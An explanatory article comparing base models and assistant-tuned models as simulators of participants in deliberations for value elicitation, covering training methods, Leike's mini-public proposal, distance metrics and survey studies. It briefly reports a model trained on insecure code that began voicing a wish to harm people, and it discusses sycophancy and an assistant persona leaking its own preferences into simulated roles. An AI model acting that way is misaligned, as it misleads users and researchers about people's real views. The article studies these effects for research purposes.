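# Base models versus assistant-tuned models as simulators of human deliberators

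## Simulated deliberation and the two kinds of model that could run it

In a simulated deliberation, language models write the parts of all the participants in a discussion. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. With a suitable prompt, it can write what a nurse from Busan or a retired farmer from Ohio might say about nuclear power. Researchers use such simulations because assembling real people is slow and expensive. Some hope to use the results for value elicitation, or finding out what people value, so that AI systems can act on those values.

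The prompt contains a few facts about the simulated nurse and the model supplies the rest, so what she says depends partly on the model. Two kinds of model could run the simulation. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. An *assistant-tuned model* is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and behave as a helpful assistant. Nearly everyone who has used a language model has used an assistant-tuned one, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

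### How developers make a base model and an assistant

A base model comes out of pretraining. Developers collect web pages, books, forum threads, news and code, and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training minimizes

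−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. This penalty favours getting frequencies right. If a certain opening leads to "yes" in 60% of cases and to "no" in 40%, the lowest average penalty goes to a model that gives 60% and 40%, and a model that always bets on "yes" does worse.

A base model continues whatever text it is given, sampling one token at a time from the probabilities it assigns. Given only a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, because its training text also includes lists of questions. A second sample from the same prompt can read as if a different person wrote it, which is why some theorists describe base models as simulators of the people behind the text.

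Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect example prompts with good answers and continue the same next-token training on them. Afterwards the model treats a question as a request, and its replies sound like one character, a polite and well-informed helper.

Preference optimization usually follows. The model produces several answers to a prompt, and human raters, or a second model trained to predict their ratings, pick the better one. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Both methods reward answers for being preferred or correct rather than for matching how often people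 write them. If raters prefer a careful answer to a blunt one in 70% of comparisons, training may push the careful answer well past 70% of draws. A *trained disposition* is a tendency that a model acquires through such training and shows across many prompts.

### One survey question, put to each

In practice, researchers have to question the two kinds of model differently. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, took economic questions from a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and put them to three pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model and the assistant-tuned model made from it. One of the prompts they print includes the question "How would you describe your household's financial situation?"

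For the base model, the researchers wrote an unfinished interview transcript with no instructions. It has the label "interviewer", the question, and then the label "participant" and a colon, after which the model continues the text. To get a Democrat's answer, the researchers added an earlier exchange in which the interviewer asks about politics and the participant replies "I am a Democrat."

The researchers instructed the assistant-tuned model to simulate a survey participant, answer as a person with a stated attribute would, and return plain text without explanation. The survey question followed as the user's message. To simulate the American public as a whole, they asked for responses reflecting "the full range of American opinion".

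Neither kind of model saw the answer options. Grief-Albert and colleagues drew 100 free-text answers per question from each model and had another language model sort them into the survey's categories. Depending on the base model, between 79% and 87% of its answers could be categorized, and the sorting instructions warned that an answer might run on into more of the interview. The two kinds of model also received different prompts, so some of any gap between them could be due to the prompt. The comparison still seems fair, because anyone running a simulation would also have to prompt each kind of model differently.

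A base model continuing a transcript writes the participant's line directly, as the next line of text. An assistant-tuned model already has a character, and it is instructed to have that character imitate somebody else. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest this "second-order simulation" as one possible explanation of their results.

### From extrapolated volition to simulated mini-publics

Errors in simulating people matter more when the simulated answers are meant to guide an AI system than when they are used for polling. The best-known ancestor of this use is coherent extrapolated volition. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should be built to act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". For example, if Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his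 volition. The proposal also takes in Fred's wish to be a better person, and it imagines people growing up "farther together", because someone who reflected alone in a padded cell would not end up where a person among others does. Under the scheme, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky left open how to compute any of this, calling the procedure "something complicated". His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reserves the scheme for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets.

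In March 2023, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed recording some real deliberations among citizens and training a model to imitate them, which a small team could do. His post, *A proposal for importing society's values*, appeared on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, with a subtitle presenting it as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition. The proposal is based on deliberative democracy, in which a mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens, studies a question, argues about it and reaches a decision. Leike would use a model because a real mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a chatbot faces millions of questions that involve some value judgement.

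The work begins by collecting value questions. Hired workers pick out chatbot conversations that involve politically or culturally sensitive topics, grey areas of the content rules, or default behaviour that people might object to. Examples include whether to refuse a request for a racist joke and how to answer a question about abortion. The collection excludes mathematics and plain matters of fact.

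People from varied backgrounds then deliberate on these questions. Beforehand, each writes a page or two about what has shaped their views, such as their upbringing, political leanings, firm moral convictions and formative experiences. Leike prefers this to a list of demographic labels because people with the same labels often disagree. An AI assistant prepares a neutral briefing with the main arguments, answers factual questions and may help to moderate. The participants talk, look for a compromise and explain how they decided. The project records the interactions and the outcome.

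The developers then fine-tune a language model on the recordings, conditioning on each participant's background text, so that the model learns to produce what a person with that background said and did. Leike considers three ways to check whether this worked. The first is the ordinary training loss, but it mostly measures the choice of individual phrases, which matters little here. The second is to have the participants rate how well the model represents them. The third, which he considers the best and most expensive, is to hold a real mini-public and see whether the simulated one reaches the same decision.

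Several copies of the model, each with a different background, deliberate on each new question. They might reach an answer by discussing it until they find a compromise, by ranked vote, or by quadratic voting, which lets a minority put more weight on what it cares about most. Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT answer for disputing it. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public, whose deliberation the user could read or even join. If the mini-public disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers. Important decisions would still go to real people.

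Unlike in Yudkowsky's idea, the simulated people in this proposal represent humanity as it is now. The developers would record new deliberations only after moral views had changed, and Leike accepts that moral progress would then move at human speed. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats this as the main drawback, since a dozen ordinary people from 2025 could end up fixing the values of a very long future. The post also asks whether companies would accept a jury whose verdict they disliked, or would handpick the jurors.

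Neither objection concerns the model that runs the simulation, and Leike did not specify whether the developers should fine-tune a base model or an assistant-tuned one. His third step is a kind of SFT, so the finished simulator would not be a pure base model in either case.

### What a simulation may be asked for

"Simulating the public" can mean several things, and a model that does one of them well may do another badly.

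The least demanding use of a simulator is to estimate a population's *present opinions*, such as how many people favour building a reactor and how the young differ from the old. Only the frequencies matter here, and an ordinary survey can check them.

Someone preparing a policy may care more about the *arguments people would raise*. For that purpose, one clear statement of a minority's reason is enough, and it hardly matters whether 8% or 20% of the simulated people give it. The harmful errors would be leaving out a reason or including one that no actual member of the group would give. These errors are harder to check for than wrong percentages. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) treats representing opinions, surfacing arguments and reproducing opinion change as separate capabilities, but it had benchmarks only for opinions and could not test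 the arguments directly.

The most ambitious request to make of a model is for the views people would hold after reflection. Real deliberations provide a partial check. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. According to the figures that Jang and colleagues use, 57.0% of the members who took a side favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% did so after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. Researchers can compare a simulation of that panel with these figures. Leike's proposal can be tested in this way because a real mini-public could always take up the same question, but coherent extrapolated volition cannot, since nobody can poll people who know far more and think far faster than anyone alive.

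### Measuring the gap between two sets of answers

For present opinions, most comparisons need a number for how far the simulated answers lie from the human ones. A common choice is the total variation distance (TVD). Write H(i) for the share of humans who choose option i and M(i) for the model's share. Then

TVD = ½ Σ |H(i) − M(i)|,

with the sum running over all the options. Suppose 60% of a city's residents want to close the main street to cars and 40% do not, while a simulation gives 85% and 15%. The two differences are 0.25 each, half their sum is 0.25, and so the TVD is 0.25. Put differently, 25 of every 100 simulated residents would have to switch sides to make the totals agree. Identical distributions give 0, and distributions with no overlap give 1.

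Random guessing provides a baseline for TVD. Tossing a coin for each resident gives a split of about 50% to 50%, a TVD of 0.10, so the simulation above did worse than random guessing even though it predicted the majority correctly. On the 59 four-option questions of Grief-Albert and colleagues, spreading the answers evenly over the options gave an average TVD of 0.271 across the whole public and six subgroups.

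The measure also ignores the order of the options, so mistaking "a great deal" for "a fair amount" counts as much as mistaking it for "not at all". It ignores who gave which answer, too. If 80% of the younger half of the city and 40% of the older half want the street closed, a simulation that swaps the two halves still gets 60% overall and a perfect score of 0. Even a TVD of 0 doesn't show that the simulated residents gave reasons a resident would recognize.

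### Two sources of leakage

*Leakage* is any influence the simulating model has on a simulated person's answers that does not come from the person being simulated. A thin description or an unlucky draw can also spoil a simulation, but neither is leakage. Leakage comes from what the model learned in training, and it has two sources.

*Post-training leakage* comes from the training that turned the model into an assistant. If the retired farmer from Ohio, whose background text describes a stubborn man, sets out both sides of the reactor question fairly and then offers a compromise, he may be acting as such a man would, or the behavior may come from the assistant training. The problem is greatest when the aim is to simulate views after reflection, because successful deliberation might also produce a calm, informed and conciliatory farmer, and a reader cannot tell the two apart from the transcript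 alone. Leike considered deliberately making simulated participants readier to compromise than real ones, and noted that this would reduce fidelity. An assistant-tuned model could introduce some of that readiness unintentionally.

*Corpus leakage* comes from the make-up of the pretraining text, including who wrote it, whom they wrote about, and what the developers filtered out. If few farmers write online but many other people write about them, a simulated farmer may talk the way outsiders imagine farmers talk. Leike lists harmful stereotypes from the pretraining data among the drawbacks of his own proposal. The Astral Codex Ten post similarly argues that a model told simply to act ethically would probably favour upper-class Western values, since upper-class Westerners wrote most of the books it learned from.

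A base model has not been through post-training, so only its training corpus can skew its personas. An assistant-tuned model inherits the same corpus, but post-training can reduce the corpus's skew as well as add skew of its own. Leike expected fine-tuning to reduce the stereotypes, though with much effort. Which kind of model distorts a simulated person less is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between present opinions, arguments and views after reflection. Evidence is lacking for frontier models because, as Grief-Albert and colleagues point out, developers do not release their base versions.

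## The theoretical case for base models

Several researchers have argued, from how language models learn, that base models should simulate people more faithfully than assistants do. None of them states the whole argument for simulated deliberation, but their claims fit together like this:

1. A model trained only to predict text can simulate the many people who write text, and it has no views of its own to impose on them.
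2. With enough text, the simulated people vary as real people do.
3. Post-training narrows that variety towards the answers raters prefer, and it gives the model one character that colours the others.
4. People who want to elicit values need simulated participants who say what real participants would say.

If all four claims hold, a base model's own traits affect the people it simulates less than an assistant-tuned model's do. The claim about post-training has the most support. The claim that simulated people vary as real people do depends on an assumption about the training corpus that its own defenders qualify.

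### A text predictor and the people it simulates

janus (2022), in *Simulators*, asked what sort of thing a model like GPT-3 is. (janus is a pseudonym, and GPT-3 was OpenAI's best-known language model at the time.) Writers on AI had mostly expected agents, which pursue goals, or oracles, which give true answers. janus argued that a text predictor is neither. Its training penalizes bad predictions whether the text is true or false, so a good predictor has to be realistic rather than correct. Where people tend to get something wrong, it should predict the wrong answer.

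The essay compares the model with the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but a failing grade reflects the student's ability, not a limit of the laws. In the same way, the model is a rule for continuing text, and the characters in the text, which janus calls simulacra, behave according to that rule. One rule can produce a supporter and an opponent of nuclear power in the same scene. janus generalizes this in the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any aims, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's power.

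To write such characters well, a model has to infer from the text so far who is probably writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article listed ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 articles, with no information about who wrote which.

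Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second and 36% only with the third, close to the true share of one third each. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time. Andreas concludes that such a model as a whole has no beliefs, since beliefs belong only to the authors it models in a given context. On this view, one model could simulate a group of deliberators without having an opinion of its own.

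But the experiment is weaker evidence that a base model can simulate a retired farmer from Ohio. Ten statements are usually enough to distinguish three types of author, whereas a page of background text leaves most of a farmer's beliefs and attachments unspecified. Andreas stresses that real models represent only narrow slices of what an author believes and wants, and that all the evidence came from English. janus also notes that a prompt severely underdetermines the real process behind a text. The model fills the gaps with whatever its corpus makes likely. So a base model that favors no position on nuclear power can still have default assumptions about what a farmer believes, and these affect the simulation much as a trained disposition would.

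What the network learns may also differ from what it was trained to do. The orthogonality thesis describes a model that has learned to predict and has acquired no other aim. janus lists it as an open question whether training produces such a model.

### A mixture of authors

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, build on Andreas and write human conversation as a mixture:

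p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next remark, and z is the speaker's state, including personality, beliefs, feelings and goals. The corpus never records z. The probability of u given c is the average of how likely a speaker in each possible state is to say u, with more weight given to states that fit c better.

Suppose a conversation near a reactor suggests a 30% chance that the speaker works at the plant and a 70% chance that he only lives nearby. If 90% of workers and 40% of neighbours want the reactor restarted, the chance that he wants it restarted is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. If he then mentions his shift at the plant, the chance that he works there might rise to 95%, which raises the chance that he wants the restart to 0.875. A good simulator spreads its predictions across the kinds of people the speaker might be when it has little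 evidence about him, and narrows them as he reveals more about himself.

The mixture also explains why two runs from one short description can produce a nurse with three children and a nurse with none. Kang and colleagues don't count this as an error, because the description fits both women. They advise experimenters to add any new details from a run to the prompt before asking more questions, or to begin with a long life story. Leike's page or two of personal background would serve the same purpose.

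The reason to expect a base model to learn this mixture lies in its training penalty. The average penalty over a corpus splits into two parts,

E[−log p_θ(u | c)] = H(p̂) + KL(p̂ ‖ p_θ),

where p̂ is the distribution of remarks in the corpus and p_θ is the model's. H(p̂) is the entropy of the corpus, the unpredictability that no model can remove. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution lies from the corpus's and equals 0 only when the two match. Training can reduce only the second part. With enough data and a large enough network, the model's probabilities should therefore approach the corpus's.

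Kang and colleagues must also assume, as they acknowledge, that the corpus is representative of how people talk. Value elicitation depends almost entirely on this assumption, which is false, and more data won't fix it. Training counts documents, and some people write far more of them than others. Suppose 10 of a town's 100 residents post 50 comments each about the reactor while the other 90 post one each. The ten have written 500 of the 590 comments, so a model that predicted the town's comments perfectly would produce comments like theirs about 85% of the time, although they are only a tenth of the residents. Describing a particular resident in the prompt helps because it shifts weight towards speakers who fit the description, but only among people who wrote something or whom others wrote about.

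Text also records what people say better than what they do. Kang and colleagues would rather ask a simulated person what she has just done than what she will do, because people write about both what they have done and what they intend to do, but often fail to do what they intend. They add that most dialogue available for training is short or consists of messages sent at intervals. Transcripts of strangers who study a question together and argue about it for three days, as the South Korean reactor panel did, must make up very little of that dialogue.

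### What preference optimization does to the mixture

For one common kind of post-training, there is a formula for what happens to the mixture. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analysed preference optimization with a penalty for drift. Such training looks for the distribution π that makes

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

as large as possible, where r(y) is the reward for answer y, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the price of drift. Up to a constant, this expression equals −β KL(π ‖ π\*), with

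π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since a divergence is never below 0, the best possible π is π\* itself. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, in which the starting model is the prior and the reward plays the part of evidence.

Take a base model as the starting point, although in practice developers usually apply SFT first. Its answers about a reactor split 50/30/20 between building it with extra safeguards, building it at once and never building it. Raters like the sound of the compromise, so it earns a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0. With β = 0.5, the compromise gets a weight of 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69, while the others keep 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by the total of 4.19 gives about 88/7/5. A higher price of drift makes the shift smaller, and a lower price makes it larger:

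| Stance | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build with safeguards | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| Build at once | 30% | 16% | 7% | 1% |
| Never build | 20% | 11% | 5% | 1% |

The two unrewarded stances keep their ratio of three to two, but their combined share falls from half of the answers to an eighth. If the reward had gone to "never build" instead, with β = 0.5, that stance would have risen from 20% to 65%. With no penalty for drift, the model would give only the best-rewarded answer. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A rater can prefer the compromise as an assistant's answer while holding one of the other views, so even perfect data on which answers people like to read would be a poor measure of what they think.

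The raters are also a narrow group. Korbak and colleagues noted in 2022 that most studies had recruited them only from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia. In two well-known projects, pairs of raters agreed about 70% of the time.

The formula gives the distance that training moves a model from its starting point, whereas a simulator's error is its distance from people. Suppose the real public splits 70/20/10 on the reactor. The base model's TVD from the public is 0.20 and the tuned model's is 0.18, so the tuned model does slightly better, even though training has shrunk its minorities too much. A reward that ignores stance leaves the split unchanged. Further training can also bring a model closer to people when people are its target. Korbak and colleagues note that ordinary supervised training reduces a model's divergence from the distribution of its examples,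 so fine-tuning on recordings of real deliberators, which Leike proposed, would move a model towards those deliberators.

### An assistant that plays a farmer

Raters mostly judge the answers a model gives as an assistant, so it isn't obvious why their taste should affect how the model simulates a farmer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an account that implies an explanation. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Someone chatting with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, is talking to something like a character in a story that the model writes.

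Each training example then works as evidence about the model's main character. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that someone who would sabotage code is more likely than others to be malicious. By the same reasoning, rewarding careful compromises would teach the model that its main character is careful and conciliatory.

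When a researcher asks an assistant-tuned model to simulate the farmer, the model might set the Assistant aside and simulate him directly, as a base model would. Or the Assistant might play him, which is the second-order simulation that Grief-Albert and colleagues suggested. Marks and colleagues distinguish faithful actors, who put their own aims aside while in character, from unfaithful ones, such as an actor playing Hamlet who uses the role to call for higher pay for actors. They apply the distinction to a hidden persona that might be playing the Assistant, but it also fits an Assistant playing a farmer. The Assistant's own aims would leak into the farmer's answers only if it were an unfaithful actor.

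An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences do affect text outside the Assistant's own turns. They wrote a user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours, such as working out a dice probability, and one it avoids, such as calculating how to poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. In this example, the model continued with "heads", which led to the favoured task, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the tuned model clearly leaned towards the favoured task, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

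Marks and colleagues suggest "persona leakage" as one possible explanation, in which training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes. Dumas, in a short post on the forum LessWrong, similarly reads the result as the Assistant having some power over the model that simulates it. The comparison with the base model is good evidence that post-training is the source of the effect. It is less clear how far the effect carries over to deliberation, because the avoided tasks were ones Claude strongly disfavours, and a mild taste for compromise might spread less.

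Tuned models do not always act as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues report that they mostly continue text as base models do when the prompt lacks chat formatting. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without that formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant persona inside the network. They had three tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five different instructions, for 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged how fully each answer played the role, and the researchers discarded answers that didn't play it at all. They then averaged the activations, the numbers inside the network while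 it writes, over the remaining answers. This gave them one vector for each role, or two if a model sometimes played the role fully and sometimes only in part. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most, to see how the roles were arranged.

The leading direction was much the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards one end and bards, ghosts and hermits towards the other. The default Assistant was almost at the very end on the consultants' side, but nearer the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues define the *assistant axis* as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average activation over all fully played roles.

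They tested the axis's effect by adding a multiple of it to a model's activations while the model wrote. When they instructed Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model developed in China. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant's end of the axis, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often led to a mystical, theatrical style.

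A mini-public would include people very unlike the Assistant. In Gemma and Llama, the roles least like the Assistant include the fool, the zealot and the narcissist, and the least similar traits include petty and irreverent. The most similar traits, depending on the model, include calm, moderate, patient and diplomatic, and in Qwen the closest roles include facilitator and moderator. A tuned model's default persona is therefore far from a stubborn or petty participant and close to the person who chairs the meeting. Distance in activation space doesn't prove that a model plays a role badly, though. Lu and colleagues measured whether models take on a role and how often they give harmful answers, but they didn't compare simulated zealots with real ones.

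Kang and colleagues go further, claiming that the personality part of z in a tuned model is largely independent of the conversation. That seems too strong. The three models in Lu and colleagues' study took on most of the 275 roles at least in part, although the study counted a role as taken on with as few as ten suitable answers out of 1,200. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant. In conversations of up to 15 turns, emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about AI moved all three models away from the Assistant.

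The axis also exists before assistant training. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the Assistant end and had them complete the words "My job is to". More of the completions then described supportive professionals such as therapists and consultants, and fewer mentioned a religious or spiritual purpose. A base model can therefore already imitate a helpful professional, and a prompt that reads like a moderated panel could elicit that character. As Marks and colleagues point out, later corpora also contain text about earlier chatbots, which gives a newer base model an AI assistant to imitate as well. A base model has fewer trained dispositions than an assistant, but it still has some.

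### Where four familiar faults come from

Kang and colleagues discuss a published list of five challenges for simulating people with language models: diversity, bias, sycophancy, alienness and generalization. They argue that the first four are "direct and expected consequences of post-training" and that base models do not share them.

Kang and colleagues' case for base models is strongest on diversity. The formula for preference optimization predicts a loss of variety wherever the reward singles out a favoured answer, and their dialogue experiments found such a loss. Their case is weaker on bias. Near the end of the paper, they write that pretraining corpora are biased too and that models learn the demographics and norms of discourse found on the web. They say tuned models typically introduce "additional biases", which implies that base models already have some. Korbak and colleagues start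 from the fact that pretrained models reproduce offensive and biased text, which is partly why developers fine-tune them.

The reward used in assistant tuning is a plausible cause of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, because raters may like answers that agree with them. But people also flatter and defer to one another in writing, and a model that predicts human text should reproduce this at whatever rate its corpus contains. At best, the mixture equation gives a reason to expect a base model to be about as sycophantic as people are.

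Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models can be alien, meaning that they behave unlike humans. Neither base nor tuned models can easily "unknow" things, so a simulated farmer may know more reactor physics than a real farmer would. Simulated people's answers to personality questionnaires are also more internally consistent than real people's. Base models sometimes drift off topic or lose track of a speaker's goals over a long conversation, so Kang and colleagues propose having a tuned model choose among a base model's drafts. Their claim should therefore be narrower. Post-training reduces diversity and adds its own bias, but some bias and some alienness are already present in the base model.

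### A likely debate and a good one

Even a base model that predicted human text perfectly would continue a debate the way such debates usually go. That is the right behavior for estimating people's present opinions, but their views after reflection are harder to estimate because much depends on what sort of debate the prompt implies. Andreas describes an experiment with questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. Language models answered about 38% of them truthfully after an ordinary prompt, 58% after a prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had deliberated carefully, and less than 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. A researcher who simulates a mini-public likewise has to choose between something like a seminar and something like a comment thread, and prediction alone doesn't determine which reveals what people value.

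Written debates also have authors. janus remarks that a fictional character is at least implicitly the puppet of a virtual author, whose intentions may differ from the character's, and that the ambitious villain's fall is a predictable pattern. A base model could make a stubborn farmer change his mind at the end of a debate because such men often do in stories. This would be corpus leakage, but it would look like successful deliberation in the transcript. Real deliberation can be less dramatic than fiction; among the South Korean panellists who took a side, opinion shifted by only about two percentage points.

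An assistant-tuned model may make simulated participants as patient as the Assistant, whereas a base model may continue a shouting match as faithfully as a seminar. This matters because people who would change their minds in a seminar might refuse to in a shouting match.

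## Survey experiments on reproducing a population's opinions

Surveys record how real people split on a question, so researchers can check simulated people against the results. In an early study, *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave a language model demographic details about people and tested whether its votes and word associations resembled those of real people. The results were encouraging, and many others began using models in place of survey respondents.

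In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked whose views a model gives when the prompt doesn't describe anyone in particular. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, on subjects from abortion to automation, to test nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models and five had been trained on human feedback.

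Because TVD ignores the order of the options, Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the options are. For N ordered options it is

W = Σᵢ |Σⱼ≤ᵢ (H(j) − M(j))|,

with i running from 1 to N − 1. Suppose everyone in a town answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" gets a W of 1, and a model that always answers "not at all" gets a W of 3. Santurkar and colleagues turned the distance into a score, 1 − W/(N − 1), which reaches 1 for a perfect match.

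Each of the 60 demographic groups in the survey resembled the American public more closely than any of the models did. OpenAI's tuned models were further from the public than its base models. The base model davinci, for example, scored 0.792 for similarity to political moderates and 0.772 for similarity to very conservative people, while the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.705 and 0.661. AI21's tuned model barely differed from its base models, so the drop in similarity depended on how a company did its post-training.

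On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its answers had converged on the most common views among liberals and moderates, so a researcher who checked only the majority answer would have judged that it simulated Democrats very well. Korbak and colleagues' formula predicts this kind of collapse when the penalty for drift is weak.

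Describing a group in the prompt helped most models a little, but the models still matched some groups better than others. Later projects often started from base models because tuned models had skewed opinions. Grief-Albert and colleagues cite the example of Joseph Suh and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on survey data to predict public opinion.

### Three ways to read an opinion from a model

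Santurkar and colleagues listed the options in the prompt beside the letters A, B, C and so on, then read the probability the model gave to each letter as the next token, instead of having it write out an answer. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to the letter for building a reactor, 0.10 to the letter for not building it, and 0.60 to other tokens. Rescaling the probabilities of the two letters to sum to 1 gives a split of 75% to 25%. Reading these *first-token probabilities* takes little compute because a single prompt yields the whole distribution.

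Alternatively, researchers can collect free-text answers and have a judge sort them, as Grief-Albert and colleagues did. Researchers can then inspect the answers, but the judge can misread them. In that study the judge was a language model, and it agreed with a member of the team on 74% of a sample of 200 answers.

A third method is to ask the model for the percentages directly. The model then writes something like "A: 60, B: 40", which researchers call a *stated* or verbalized distribution.

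Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that these methods test two different abilities. In *emulation*, the model answers as one person at a time, and many such answers are tallied to get the population's split. In *estimation*, the model predicts the split directly. First-token probabilities belong with emulation because they are the rates at which repeated sampling would pick each answer letter. A model might correctly predict that 40% of farmers oppose a reactor and still be unable to talk like a farmer.

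### What letters and option order do to the answers

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) exposed a serious weakness of first-token probabilities. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people. The survey, run by the US Census Bureau, covers plain facts such as sex, income and health insurance.

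Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, but nearly everyone asked whether they have given birth in the past year answers no. If a model's answers depended on what was asked, they should vary much more on the first question than on the second. But the base models' answers varied about equally on both. The amount of variation depended on the model's size and hardly at all on the question.

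The models' tendency to choose the letter A explains much of this. To measure it, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reassigned the answers to the letters in every possible order, up to a limit, and calculated how much more often than chance a model picked A. Every model showed the tendency to some degree. It was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in tuned models as in base models. People filling in a written questionnaire also favour the first option, but the models tended to pick A even when it did not come first.

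The usual correction is to average a model's answers over the different orders of the options. If a model picks A 80% of the time whatever the question, it answers yes 80% of the time when "yes" is option A and 20% of the time when "no" is. The average is 50%, which looks like an evenly divided public but contains no information about the public. After this correction, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were not reliably closer to the census, except among the largest models. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

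Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this to reinterpret which groups the models resemble. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models came closest to moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, and suggested that the models had learned from similar pools of writers on the internet. In the same surveys, these groups' answers are more evenly spread than those of other groups in their categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched badly, have the least even answers. A model that answered at random would show the same pattern. Santurkar and colleagues found that their results held when they reordered the options, but this doesn't rule out random answering, because random answers are closest to those of an evenly divided group in any order.

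A base model can score better than a tuned one by spreading its answers evenly, even if its answers reflect nothing about the public. Suppose people split 40/30/20/10 over four options. A uniform spread has a TVD of 0.20, whereas a model that always gives the most popular answer has a TVD of 0.60. The second model correctly identifies the most popular answer, but its error is three times as large. A claim that base models preserve the variety of human opinion therefore needs a comparison with uniform guessing as well as with a tuned model.

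Wording is another problem. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models react to the phrasing of a question as people do. People tend to agree with statements, for example, so "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now?" draws more agreement than a neutral version, but a few misspelled words don't change their answers. Tjuatja and colleagues built 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions and drew 50 answers to each question from nine models.

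None of the nine models behaved like people throughout, and all of them reacted to misspellings. The most human-like was a base model, Llama 2 70B. The chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than their base versions to most of the changes that sway people, but more to misspellings, whose effects were on average 81% larger. Whether that makes base models better simulators depends on the purpose. Someone predicting a poll wants a leading question to sway the simulated respondents, but someone trying to find out what people value probably doesn't.

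### Three matched pairs, tested on both tasks

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested emulation mainly with free-text answers, which avoid the problem with letters. The three matched pairs were base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. Each model simulated the whole public, as well as Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes. To test estimation, the researchers asked the tuned model for percentages and gave the base model an unfinished text that introduced an estimated distribution and stopped where the first number should go.

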